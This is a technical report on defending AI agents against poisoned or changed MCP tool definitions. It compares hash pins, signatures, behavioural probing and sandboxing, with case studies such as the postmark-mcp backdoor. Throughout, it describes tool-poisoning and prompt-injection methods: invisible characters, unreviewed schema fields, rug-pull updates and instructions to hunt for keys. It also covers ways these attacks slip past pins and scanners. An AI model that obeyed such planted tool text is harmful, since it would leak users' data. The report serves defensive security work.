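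Each cell of the table shows how many of the eight harmful changes the policy caught, followed by how many of the three harmless ones set off a false alarm.

| Preparation of the text | Name | Name and description | All fields the protocol defines | Whole received object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 6, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Sorted keys | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 6, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Sorted keys, normalised text | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 5, 1 | 6, 1 |
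| Sorted keys, resolved references | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 6, 1 | 7, 1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 5, 0 | 6, 0 |

A pin on only the normalised name and description caught one of eight harmful changes and raised no false alarms. Such a pin would seem to be working well, because the only sign of trouble would be a successful attack. Hashing the whole tool definition, with sorted keys and resolved references, caught seven of the eight and raised one false alarm.

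The second policy caught six changes that the first missed. Five were in parts of the definition that a typical approval dialog doesn't show: the accepted parameters, the title, the behaviour hints, the way the client transmits an argument, and a field that the protocol doesn't define. The sixth added invisible characters to the description itself. These characters change the order in which the text appears on screen, so a person and a model read different things.

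Sorting keys and resolving references removed false alarms without hiding any of the harmful changes. Resolving references is useful in practice because a developer can change one FastMCP setting and alter a schema's text but not its meaning. By default, FastMCP resolves references on the server before sending a schema, for clients that can't, and a developer can turn this off.

Normalising the text is a worse choice. The version in this test collapsed repeated spaces, deleted some invisible characters and replaced certain variant characters with standard ones. This removed the false alarm about spacing, but it also stripped the invisible characters from the harmful description before hashing, so that description still matched the pin. It doesn't help against look-alike letters either, because it leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged. Rundgren and colleagues leave strings untouched, which is the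 better rule for a security pin. Text normalisation would make sense only if spacing changes were so common that reviewers had stopped reading them.

These scores don't estimate how many real attacks a pin would catch, because the same person wrote the tools, the changes and the policies, and a ninth harmful change could have shifted every score. The reasons for the results apply beyond this test, since editing a field that a hash leaves out never changes the hash.

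A reviewer also has to see whatever the hash covers. The documentation for mcpseal describes comparing the old and new descriptions after a mismatch. If only the schema has changed, the descriptions are identical, and the reviewer may conclude that the alarm was false. The comparison should name the changed field and show any invisible characters.

### When a library discards fields

A library usually parses a tool definition into an object with predefined fields before a program uses it. The protocol's Python kit silently drops unknown top-level fields from the definition. jkelly-dev1 found that a client that hashes the parsed object can therefore get a matching hash even when the definition contains a new, unreviewed field. The project's client had to get the unprocessed response from the kit to detect that field.

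If the client builds the model's context from the same parsed object it hashed, the extra field never reaches the model, and the match is correct for everything the agent uses. The match can be unsafe when one program checks the hash and another builds the context. For example, a gateway may hash the parsed object but forward the original text to an agent whose library keeps every field, so the agent receives a field the gateway never checked.

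A safe gateway hashes exactly what it forwards. It can hash and forward the original definition, or it can parse the definition, then hash and forward only the parsed result. It may leave a constantly changing field, such as a timestamp, out of the hash if it also deletes that field before forwarding the definition.

Prompts are harder to cover because a server can legitimately fill in a prompt differently for each request. A client can pin the list of prompts, but a prompt may have no single text to approve. The August 2026 Deadbugz campaign delivered its instructions through `prompts/get`.

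### Schemas that point outside the definition

All 20 policies missed one harmful change. The approved schema referenced an online document that specified what the tool accepts. Somebody later edited that document, but the tool definition stayed the same byte for byte, so every hash matched.

According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), the July revision let tool schemas use all of the current JSON Schema vocabulary and added requirements for references. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids software from automatically fetching references to web addresses. Developers may offer fetching as an option, but it must be off by default. If software can't validate a schema because an outside reference is missing, it should reject the schema rather than treat it as allowing anything.

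A client that follows these rules never loads the edited document. The risk remains for clients that have fetching turned on or don't follow the rules. The server may also use the outside document to decide which arguments to accept, in which case editing the document amounts to changing the server's code.

jkelly-dev1 names two remedies. The registry can refuse to pin a definition that contains an outside reference. Or it can fetch the document and pin that as well, which means following any further references inside it, storing all the copies and making sure clients use them instead of the live versions. Refusal is much simpler and fits the protocol's default. The price is losing some legitimate tools until their developers copy the outside text into the definition.

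Icons create a similar gap because a definition usually contains only the address of an image. The owner can replace the image, perhaps with another company's logo, without changing the address or the hash. The protocol also lets a server put the image data directly in the definition, in which case the hash covers it. A description that tells the model to consult instructions on a web page has the same weakness as an image address, so a reviewer should treat it as an outside reference even though it is ordinary prose.

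### The same definition from another server

jkelly-dev1 tested copied definitions with a trusted server and a second server that reported the same name and offered an identical tool definition. When the client stored its pins under the name that each server reported, it treated the second server's tool as already approved. When it stored them under the command that the host uses to start each server, it found no pin for the second server's tool and refused it.

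The hash was correct in both cases because the text was the same. The outcomes differed only because of the label under which the client stored the pin, so step 5 takes the server's identity from the host's configuration.

The label also has to be specific enough to distinguish one pin from another. In ai-tool-guard's sample store, the label consists of a server identifier and a tool name, so if a firm pins the same tool for testing and for live use under the same server identifier, the second pin overwrites the first. One web address can be written in several ways, so the client should convert it to a standard form before using it as a label.

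A launch command identifies a location on disk, not the program stored there, which is a reason to store an artifact digest as well.

### Do the missed changes influence models?

A change that no reviewer can see may still be harmless if it doesn't affect the agent. jkelly-dev1 tested the effects of five changes that a description-only pin misses, using 60 calls each to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each change, each model performed the same task six times with the original definition and six times with the changed one.

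Most of the changes did not affect either model's behavior. A misleading title did not lead the models to call the wrong tool, and an instruction in an undefined field did not change which tool they used. The marker that copies an argument into a network header had no visible effect, as expected, since it acts on the client's network traffic. A false hint that a tool only reads data made no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra. The result for Claude Opus 5 was inconclusive because the model always looked up the ticket first and never reached the decision the test was meant to measure.

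The models responded differently to the fifth change, which widened the schema to accept undeclared arguments and added a parameter for an outside web address. Claude Opus 5 refused to call the tool in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra called it in all six and included a ticket number that the approved schema had no field for. GPT-5.6 Terra didn't fill in the outside address, so the test shows that the change affected what the model sent, but not that any data was stolen. Four further calls showed that Claude refused because of the new parameter, whose default value pointed to an outside collector.

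With six trials per cell, a finding of no effect is weak evidence. If a change steered a model one time in five, six trials would miss it about a quarter of the time. The evidence for a difference between the models is much stronger, because a six-to-zero split would arise by chance only about once in 460 comparisons. But that difference comes from one task, with one model per vendor, and the project publishes the scores without the full record of each trial.

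The five changes also left out an obvious attack, which is to put a plain instruction in a parameter's description. Models receive that text, but a pin on the tool's main description doesn't detect changes to it. So the test probably understates how much an attacker could do when only the main description is pinned.

Whether some other fields reach the model depends on the host. In these tests, Anthropic's interface for calling Claude accepted only a tool's name, description and input schema, and rejected a request with any other field. OpenAI's accepted an unknown field but didn't show whether the model received it. A host can also copy a title or a hint into the description before sending it to the model. A registry that serves many hosts can't know which of them do this, so it should also hash the fields that models supposedly never see.

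### Replacing definitions with a local copy

A client can give the model a stored copy of the tool definitions and ignore the ones the server sends, rather than check each one. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a program that writes a server's tool definitions into the application's own code, where they change only when a developer updates them, typically after code review. The agent's tool calls still go to the original server.

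Vercel claims that this prevents prompt injection through tool descriptions. It does stop later changes from reaching the model, even if the server sends each client a different definition. But the copied text may already contain malicious instructions, so somebody still has to read it. The live server also still returns the tool's results and can put instructions in them.

A client that checks definitions stops using a tool when its definition changes, and somebody learns about the change. A client with a stored copy keeps using that copy, which avoids an interruption over a harmless edit, but the copy can stop matching the server.

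Suppose `find_invoice` starts to require a customer number. An agent using a stored copy of the old definition sends only the invoice number, and the server returns an error. The protocol recommends showing such errors to the model so it can correct its call, and the error may well explain what is missing. The model is then following text that nobody reviewed, which the stored copy was meant to prevent.

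This kind of breakage is common. Ameur and colleagues found 1,197 schema changes, of which 580 left every old call valid. In the other 617, an old call might fail or their software couldn't rule it out. Removing or renaming a tool also breaks a stored copy.

A call can also succeed and do the wrong thing. If a payment tool switches its amount from dollars to cents, its schema may still specify a number, with the new unit mentioned only in the description. An agent using the old definition would send 50 to pay 50 dollars, but the tool would pay 50 cents. A client that checked the whole definition would have detected the new description and stopped before making the call.

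Some servers partly support replacement. In *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, an assessment by the server's own makers, Lawrence (2026) explains that an operator can set fixed description text in a configuration file. Tool names and parameter descriptions can still steer an agent. The server can also load edited tools from a shared collection within about a minute, without an approval step. The operator controls all of this, so it gives a client no assurance. Lawrence recommends capturing the live tool list and comparing it with the last approved copy whenever the source changes.

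That comparison works well with replacement. The model receives only the stored copy, while the client checks the live definitions in the background and suspends any tool whose definition no longer matches. If the firm has pinned a package's exact code on its own machines, the stored copy is unlikely to become outdated, because the definitions normally change only with the code. If the tool is on a remote server and the client doesn't check the live definitions, the firm will learn of a change only from failed calls or wrong results.

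## What a matching hash does not show about a tool's behaviour

A matching pin proves that the model is reading the text a reviewer approved, but not that the reviewer was right to approve it (premise 3) or that the tool still does what the text describes (premise 5). If a reviewer approves a poisoned definition, the mistake is also hard to correct later, because the definition still matches its pin and no alert prompts anyone to reread it.

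### How well people spot a harmful definition

The evidence on human judgment is discouraging, though it comes from users, not professional reviewers. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) reports a study in which 20 participants chose MCP servers from a platform that included four malicious ones, and 15 picked at least one of those. The researchers then warned the participants and asked them to find the malicious servers. Eight found none, and only one found all four. Of the 12 who found any, five could explain how tool poisoning worked, and nobody could explain all four attacks.

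*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) found that people could not tell carefully written harmful tool descriptions from harmless ones, and that automated detectors caught at most 4.25% of the harmful ones. A professional reviewer has more time and knows what to look for, but closer reading won't help if a dangerous tool's description reads just like a safe one's. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as the tool's code or proof of who published it.

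Where people read definitions matters too. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven MCP clients in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* and found that five had no static check of the definitions they received. Claude Desktop and Cline showed all of a call's parameters in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values. Someone who approves dozens of calls a day may well not bother to scroll. A registry has an advantage because its reviewer can read the whole definition before any task is waiting for approval.

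### What scanners catch and what they flag by mistake

A firm with hundreds of tools will want software to do the first review. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran Invariant Labs' scanner on them. It detected four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It missed the others partly because it mainly reads descriptions, while many of the test servers hid their attacks in launch commands, startup code, prompts or other components. The scanner also has to start a server to scan it, so malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes. Reviewers should therefore scan on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value.

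False alarms are as much of a problem as misses. If a firm reviewed 1,000 definitions, one of them harmful, at the error rates of Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner, it would get about 72 false alarms and probably miss the harmful definition.

Scanners that examine code also misjudge tools. *MalTool* (2026) reports that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, raised no false alarms on harmless tools, while more sensitive scanners raised many. Two of the researchers inspected 200 harmless tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them. Even this combination often missed tools that corrupted data or used up the machine's resources. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), some of the false alarms arise because a language model that judges a tool by its description tends to label powerful tools unsafe, even when their power is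 justified.

*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Classifiers trained on example tool descriptions were very good at recognising malicious ones. No single word or feature identified the malicious descriptions, and the classifiers had to rely on context. This is encouraging for known styles of attack, but Dai and colleagues' result suggests that an attacker can tailor a description to get past the detector.

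On this evidence, a scanner can help a reviewer decide which definitions to read first, but a clean scan isn't enough reason to approve a definition. Premise 3 holds reasonably well for crude instructions such as "read the user's SSH key" but poorly for harm that isn't visible in the text.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

The best-known case of a harmful tool with a harmless-looking definition is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The security company Koi disclosed it in September 2025. Its author had copied the public code of Postmark's own MCP server and published it under the same name on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which blind-copied an outside address on every email an agent sent.

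The *postmark-mcp* package was clean for only about two days. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the author uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September. A copy of ReversingLabs' page for the package from 29 September fits this, as it lists the clean version 1.0.9 as 14 days old. These dates rule out the several months of clean releases that some later accounts describe. Koi's remark that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious was about tools in general.

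The harm came through an update, but after only about two days. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first affected version. Anyone who first installed the package on or after that version's release, and took the latest version, got the backdoor immediately. That period covered most of the package's short life, since Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

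The amount of mail the author received is unknown. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on a guess that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total.

A hash of the tool definitions would have kept matching, because the new line was in the code. Pinning the artifact digest of a clean version would have blocked 1.0.16. But a firm that first reviewed the package on 18 September would have pinned the backdoored version, unless its reviewer had read line 231. A check on the publisher would have caught the package at any version, because it was an impostor from the start. Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had never published its server on npm.

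### How much an artifact digest fixes

If a server runs on the firm's own machines, a digest can prevent its code from changing without notice, but its tools' answers can still change. In a census reported in *ProbeID* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues sent a fixed set of requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers, then repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to answer differently, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

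Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. These servers depend on a software kit that accepts a wide range of releases of a validation library, and the reinstallation apparently brought in a different release with different error messages. A digest of the server's own package would still have matched, because the library is a separate package. A digest of a container image that includes every library would have covered the validation library, as would a lock file with a hash for each dependency.

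The other four tools got their answers from live services, and no digest on the user's machine can keep those answers from changing. Three reported the weather or air quality, so their answers needed to change to be useful. The fourth recommended pages of AWS documentation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between its current and original answers rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55, while two other tools on the same server didn't change at all.

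Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of the seven, so the census is not an estimate of how many tools turn harmful. It does show that a version number guarantees little about how a tool behaves. Configuration can also change a tool's output. An eighth tool gave a new answer because a folder on the researchers' own machine had been renamed, and they left it out of the count.

Premise 5 is therefore close to true for a local server if the digest covers all its libraries, the firm controls its configuration and the tool doesn't rely on an outside service. For a remote server, it is an assumption about the operator. A firm that can't accept that assumption can run its own copy of the server, if the operator publishes the code.

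### Valid calls that change meaning

Even an honest operator can cause harm while a tool's definition stays the same. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared official releases of several MCP servers and found that the same call could have different effects in different releases. In version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a server for querying databases, one call changed the database despite read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five trials. Similarly, an older release of the reference server for Git, a system for tracking versions of code, treated an argument as a command option and created a file, while a patched release rejected the argument.

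In both cases the relevant definitions were identical before and after the fix, so a pin on them would match both the vulnerable and the patched version. A firm could approve the patched release, pin its definitions and get no warning if somebody later rolled the server back to the vulnerable one.

A call can also have an unexpected effect if the server version that runs it is not the one whose definition the model read. For example, when a call doesn't mention privacy, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server creates a private repository, but version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If the model reads the newer definition and omits the setting, and the older version runs the call, private code can become public. Kim and Kang confirmed this with local software that recorded the requests, so no real repositories were involved.

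The two GitHub versions have different definitions, so a client that fetched the list again would see a mismatch. But clients check pins when they receive a list, and a call may then wait a long time for a person's approval. Kim and Kang tested such a delay with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool whose default recipient changed while the call was on hold. The server announced the change, but the software kept the old arguments, and all 12 held calls went to the new recipient. The same mismatch can arise without a delay if several copies of a server share one address and an update has reached only some of them.

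The simplest remedy is to run a call only on the exact version of the tool whose definition the model read, and to discard the call otherwise. This is safe but also blocks harmless calls. Kim and Kang propose a finer check. When the model writes a call, a gateway records the version that the definition came from. It may also record one replacement version, if an analysis of the replacement's source code shows that this call would stay within its permitted effects. The replacement can run the call only after the original version has shut down. Any other version needs a new call and, where the firm requires it, a new approval.

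A comparison of the two approaches used six calls written for GitHub's version 1.4.0 and then redirected to 1.3.0. Three calls asked for a private repository, and three left the setting out. The exact-version rule blocked all six. Accepting the older release for every call let all six through and made three repositories public. The finer check allowed the three calls that asked for a private repository and blocked the others.

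The added delay is well under a millisecond on one machine and about 10 milliseconds for a typical call in a larger installation. The analysis is the larger burden, because it requires the source code and a reviewed profile of each tool. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for four tools and applied them to 32 releases. Twenty-nine needed no further work, but the other three, all releases of DBHub, contained reorganised code that a person had to look at. A firm can't do this analysis for a remote service whose source code is secret.

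A much easier approach is to make the agent state every setting that affects security instead of relying on defaults. This would have solved the GitHub problem, but it doesn't always work. Older releases of Microsoft's Azure server ignored the setting that was supposed to block public network access.

### Testing behaviour with trial calls

If nobody can inspect a tool's code, a client can still check its answers. ProbeID does this in the following way:

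1. At approval, it generates valid inputs from the tool's schema, including extreme values and different combinations of optional fields.
2. It runs them and stores the answers, leaving out parts that always vary, such as timestamps.
3. Before later use, it picks some of the inputs at random, runs them again and measures how far the new answers are from the stored ones.
4. If the distance is above a threshold, it refuses the tool.

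If a tool now answers a share $\phi$ of its inputs differently, the chance that at least one of $m$ random test calls hits an affected input is $1-(1-\phi)^m$. With eight calls, a change to 30% of answers shows up about 94% of the time, a change to 15% about 73%, and a change to one input in a thousand less than 1%. Chen and colleagues' measurements on a live server agreed closely with the formula.

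A single different answer isn't always enough to refuse a tool, because legitimate tools can give varying answers. A tool is refused only when the distance between its earlier and current answers exceeds its normal variation plus a margin that shrinks as the number of test calls grows. When Chen and colleagues applied a rule of up to 32 calls per tool to the last round of their census, the margin was about 0.24 for a tool with 32 calls. A tool that normally never varied would pass with up to about 24% of its answers changed. For a tool with only one test call, the margin was about 1.36, so the tool could never fail, because the largest possible distance is 1.

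The rule refused three of the seven tools that had changed. Three of the other four had only one test input, and the fourth was so variable that no answer could have exceeded its threshold. The rule also refused one tool by mistake because of a timeout. None of the seven changes was an attack, so more refusals wouldn't necessarily have been better.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested harmful replacements. They gave an agent 16 tasks and secretly replaced its servers with versions that had identical definitions but returned some wrong values. Without checks, the agent received a wrong value in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could verify, and 15 of the 16 tasks were affected. With checks, this fell to 20 of 1,159 calls and nine tasks. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both conditions, so a firm that looked only at whether its agents finished their tasks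 would not have noticed the wrong values.

All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One did calculations on stored data, but the test calls asked for data that didn't exist, so the real and fake tools returned the same error. The other accepted complicated input. The software could generate only seven different tests for it, and none reached the change. More calls of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

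These checks made 126,428 test calls. A later version, which used at most 32 calls per check and looked only for exact equality, made 8,412 test calls and left 22 wrong values and eight affected tasks. That is still about seven test calls for each real one, not counting the 152,348 calls used to record and calibrate the original answers. If a remote service charges by the call, the checks could cost more than the work itself. The researchers chose these settings after seeing earlier results, so the results might be worse with a new set of tools.

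Test calls also can't detect harm that doesn't appear in the tool's answer. With postmark-mcp, for example, the agent's email still went out as requested. The comparison is only valid if the tool was behaving correctly when the client recorded its answers. An operator who learns the test inputs can make the server answer those correctly and misbehave on the rest, so ProbeID keeps its selection secret. Testing a tool that sends money or deletes files requires a separate environment that can be reset, which an outside operator may not offer.

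Deadbugz's tools continued to return normal text, so comparing their answers would have revealed nothing. But the test calls would have triggered the switch to malicious instructions, and a reviewer who made a few dozen calls and then fetched the tool list and prompts again would have seen them. Another attacker can evade this check by setting the counter to 1,000 calls or delaying the switch until a set date.

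### Restricting what a tool can reach

The remaining proposals are meant to limit the damage if a tool turns harmful. Nik Kale, an engineer, recommends in a guest article for VentureBeat that each tool declare the network addresses it contacts. Software running beside the server then watches its connections and stops the tool if it contacts any other address. A currency converter that had declared one source of exchange rates couldn't send data elsewhere. This closes part of the gap left by pins because it restricts what the code does, whatever the definition contains.

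Kale says these checks and a check on the format of results together add less than 10 milliseconds per call, but describes no measurements. Someone also has to review each list of addresses and update it when the tool legitimately changes. A tool that fetches arbitrary web pages can't have a useful list. More importantly, the firm can watch connections only on machines it controls. A proxy between the agent and a remote server can inspect the request and the answer, but it can't show where the operator sends the data afterwards.

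Limiting the package to an approved list of network connections probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, even on the firm's own machine. The backdoor added an extra recipient to emails that the package sent through Postmark. The package only needed to connect to Postmark, which any sensible list would have allowed, and Postmark's own servers would have delivered the copy. To catch the backdoor, a firm would have had to inspect the contents of the request, for instance by sending a test email and checking every recipient.

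Kale's format check has a similar weakness. It can flag a result with an unexpected field, but a field that allows any text can still contain instructions to the model.

A sandbox restricts a local program more broadly, for example by running it in a container with no access to the user's files or passwords. This would limit a server that starts reading private files after an update. Each container takes work to set up, and some tools will fail until somebody gives them access to a folder they need. A firm can also record the program's requests to the operating system to open files or connections. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares such records with a scanner that reads tool lists in advance. The comparison leaves out 2,068 sessions in which the agent used only built-in tools, because there was no server to scan.

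Even if the server is confined, a poisoned definition can still lead the agent to read the files itself. In the Deadbugz attack, the server only had to send text, and the agent would have searched for the keys with its own tools. The restrictions therefore have to apply to the agent too. Fogel recommends that fixed policies control sensitive file reads, outgoing email and changes to code repositories, regardless of what any tool definition contains. Requiring a person to decide each time brings back the approval fatigue that Huang and colleagues describe, so it is better to block anything the agent never needs.

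With a remote service, the firm can restrict only the access and data it provides. It could give the bookkeeping server behind `find_invoice` read-only access to invoices and keep customers' bank details out of the calls. The operator could still copy every invoice the server retrieves without causing a hash mismatch.

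## Signed definitions and pinned hashes compared

A matching pin shows that someone at the firm approved exactly this text, while a valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key issued it, whether or not anyone at the firm has read it.

The two checks look like this. Let $d$ be the definition a client receives and $d_0$ the one a reviewer approved, both in canonical form. With a hash function $H$, the pin check is

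$$H(d) = H(d_0)$$

and the signature check is

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, d, \sigma) = 1$$

where $pk$ is the publisher's public key and $\sigma$ is the signature that arrives with the definition. The approved text $d_0$ appears only in the first check. A pin therefore accepts a single text, while a signature check accepts every text that the key's holder has ever signed or will sign.

The word "pin" is somewhat confusing here because security engineers also talk about pinning a publisher's key. A client that pins a public key stores it and rejects signatures made with any other key. This restricts who can sign a tool definition, but the signer can still change the definition's text.

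### Four situations

Suppose a firm has approved `find_invoice`, and the bookkeeping server's publisher signs every definition.

If the publisher rewrites an unclear description and signs it, a client that checks only signatures accepts the new text immediately. A client that checks pins blocks the tool until someone reviews the change, even if the change fixes a security problem.

If the publisher turns hostile, a poisoned description passes the signature check but fails the pin check. Signatures would not have stopped Deadbugz, whose operator could have signed both the harmless and the malicious text with the same key.

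Someone who steals the publisher's key can also produce valid signatures, but still has to get the signed text to the client, for example by breaking into the server. If the publisher keeps the key on that server, one break-in is enough to do both. If the key is stored elsewhere, an intruder on the server can alter definitions but can't sign them, and the signature check detects the change. Signatures are most useful in this case because they also protect new customers, who have no pin yet.

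An impostor who edits a tool's definition can't sign it as the real publisher, but one who copies the definition exactly can also copy its signature, which the real server sends to every client. The copied signature is still valid because it covers the definition and not the server that sends it. To prevent this, the signed text has to include the server's address. Pins stored under each server's configured address already prevent it.

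### ETDI step by step

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed an extension to MCP that uses both checks. The name stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. It works like this:

1. **Key distribution.** The publisher creates a key pair and keeps the private key secret. Clients get the public key with the host application, from a trusted key registry, or through a public key infrastructure, a system of authorities that vouch for keys.
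2. **Signing.** The publisher signs the whole definition, including the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change requires a new version and a new signature.
3. **Verification.** The client checks the signature with the claimed publisher's key before the user or the model sees the tool. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or block calls to it.
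4. **Comparison.** The client looks up the last approved version of the tool. If the version numbers are the same, it also compares the hash of the new content with the stored hash.
5. **Prompt.** The client asks the user to approve a tool it has not seen before, a newer version, or changed content under the same version number.
6. **Storage.** The client stores the tool's ID, version, permissions and content hash.

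The hash in the last step is a pin. ETDI leaves approval to the user, but an organisation could assign it to a trained reviewer.

Step 1 relies on whoever distributes the keys to establish who owns each one. If a key registry lists an impostor's key under a well-known name, the impostor's signatures become valid. Shipping keys with the host application avoids this for a few large publishers but is impractical for thousands of small ones. Bhatt and colleagues also describe a variant based on OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, in which an identity provider issues signed tokens tied to a tool's version and permissions. The provider can revoke tokens quickly, but every client then depends on it.

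An impostor could also present an exact copy of the original definition with its original signature, because the fields that the publisher signs don't include a server address. The impostor wouldn't need to forge a signature, which Bhatt and colleagues correctly argue is impossible without the private key.

### What ETDI does when a definition changes

In the paper's pseudo-code, if the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the client logs "Tampering detected" and then asks the user to approve the tool again. The signature check has already passed, so nobody altered the text on its way to the client. Either the publisher changed it without raising the version number, or someone else has the signing key.

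Refusing the tool would fit better with the rule that every change needs a new version. Asking the user instead avoids breaking a working tool if an honest publisher forgets to raise the version number. But the user has little basis for deciding, because the client has stored only a hash of the old definition and can't show what changed.

The treatment of older versions is a more serious gap. When a definition arrives with a lower version number than the approved one, the pseudo-code logs a warning and includes a comment that a policy should determine whether to allow, warn or block. Without such a policy, the client stores the older version as approved and accepts it with no prompt.

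This permits the replay of old signed definitions and also lets a hostile publisher bypass the pin. The publisher could sign a new poisoned definition with a version number below the approved one, and the client would accept it without asking for approval, because it compares hashes only when the version numbers are equal. The code is a simplified sketch, and a real implementation may well close this gap. The simplest fix is to ignore version numbers when deciding whether to trust a definition, and to ask for approval whenever its hash hasn't already been approved.

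ETDI is also meant to detect changes to the backend behind a tool's definition. A publisher can include a hash of the backend's interface contract, which formally describes the requests the service accepts and the answers it returns. If the contract changes, so does the hash, and the publisher has to issue a new version. This would reveal a new parameter on the backend even if the tool's description stayed the same.

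The contract doesn't cover the code that handles requests, and the publisher computes the hash, so a dishonest publisher can change the code and leave the hash unchanged. In the paper's example of a rug pull, a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" gets new server-side logic that searches the user's documents for financial information, but it keeps its old version number. This doesn't require any change to the definition or the contract. Another part of the proposal, a policy engine that checks each action against rules about what the tool may access, might stop the attack, but only if the host actually controls the tool's access to files.

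Bhatt and colleagues base their case for ETDI on its design. They link to demonstration code but report no measurements of how many attacks ETDI stops or how users respond to its prompts. The later tests described below are relevant to parts of the design, but none of them ran ETDI.

### Signing each call

In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) use "signed manifest" to mean a signed record of a single tool call, not a signed tool definition. When the model asks for a tool, software on the operator's side records the task, the tool, the permissions it needs and the time. The software checks this record against the operator's policy and signs it with the operator's key. Just before the call runs, the software verifies the signature, then adds the record to a log in which later tampering would be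 detectable.

The signature proves that the call passed the operator's checks and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not who wrote the tool's definition or whether anyone reviewed it.

The researchers also tested the system with individual parts switched off:

| Configuration | Invalid manifests accepted | Replayed requests detected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| Without signing | 18.7% | 61.3% |
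| Without the time check | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Without canonical form | 6.7% | 95.2% |

The last row is further evidence that canonical form matters for security as well as convenience. The 0.8% acceptance rate is surprising because forging a modern signature should be practically impossible. Those acceptances probably came from the other checks or the implementation.

Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, regardless of workload size. A major cause of the failures was the delay between revoking a signing key and updating the software that verifies signatures. A company would probably turn the check off if its agents lost a fifth of their calls to these failures.

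These figures are weak evidence. The main workloads were synthetic, and nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper's description because its table of settings has placeholders where the signature scheme and the number of runs should be.

### Admitting a server without trusting all its tools

A signature can also cover a statement about the server as a whole. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that does this in Enclawed, the agent software from Metere's company. A server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address. The document identifies the server and states how sensitive the data it handles may be, for example "internal" or "restricted".

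Before using the server, the host checks that it trusts the signing key, that the key hasn't expired, and that the key's owner may vouch for that level of sensitivity. It then verifies the signature, compares the level with the one the task requires, and checks the server's address against any permitted addresses listed in the document. A failed check blocks the connection in the stricter edition of Enclawed. In the open edition, it produces a warning and the host may continue.

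The proposal's most useful rule is "Admitting a server MUST NOT be read as authorizing all its tools." The host keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server, checks it on every call, and refuses any tool not on it, even if the server advertises that tool.

Metere built the system so that Enclawed could use Google's Gmail server. Google publishes no signed document of this kind, so Enclawed admits the server through a configuration it signs locally. The firm's own list of allowed tools then limits the agent to reading and drafting mail, and the host refuses a request to delete everything before the request reaches the network.

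Neither the signed document nor the list of names covers tool definitions. Metere leaves changes in those definitions to a separate monitor, which would again rely on trust on first use, taking the first definition it sees after admission as the baseline.

In the tests, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the allowlist and 14,378 forged documents. The host refused all of them. This was expected because a name had to match exactly and the model had no trusted key. The tests show that the software handles odd input correctly, but they don't cover what a hostile server could do through a permitted tool.

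A smaller set of adversarial tests was more revealing because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't tie a document to particular addresses. The list of permitted addresses fixes this, but it is optional, and a document without one is valid at any address.

The design has no way to revoke a stolen key before it expires. The extension's status is also slightly unclear, because the paper describes it as not yet submitted to MCP's maintainers but cites a numbered MCP proposal in the acknowledgements.

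### Signed releases that leak data

The most direct test of signatures is in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026). Its signatures cover a server's whole package, including the code, so they protect more than signed definitions do. The researchers wrote five MCP servers for tasks such as handling documents and mail, then wrote updates with hidden code that leaked confidential data. Every release did its advertised job and carried a valid signature from the expected publisher. A firm faces the same situation when a publisher turns hostile, loses its key or includes a compromised library.

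Data leaked in 114 of 153 attack runs (74.5%) when signature checks and a pinned publisher key were the only defence. The researchers attribute 108 of these to the tool. In the other six, the agent itself passed on protected data, as it also did with the clean release. Adding limits on files and network destinations, and labels that track confidential data, reduced the total to 51. The researchers detected no leaks with their own system, which runs each call in disposable copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see.

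The researchers used their own attacks, so the 74.5% figure doesn't measure how often signed tools leak in practice. But the result confirms that a valid signature is no evidence of good behaviour, even when it covers the code.

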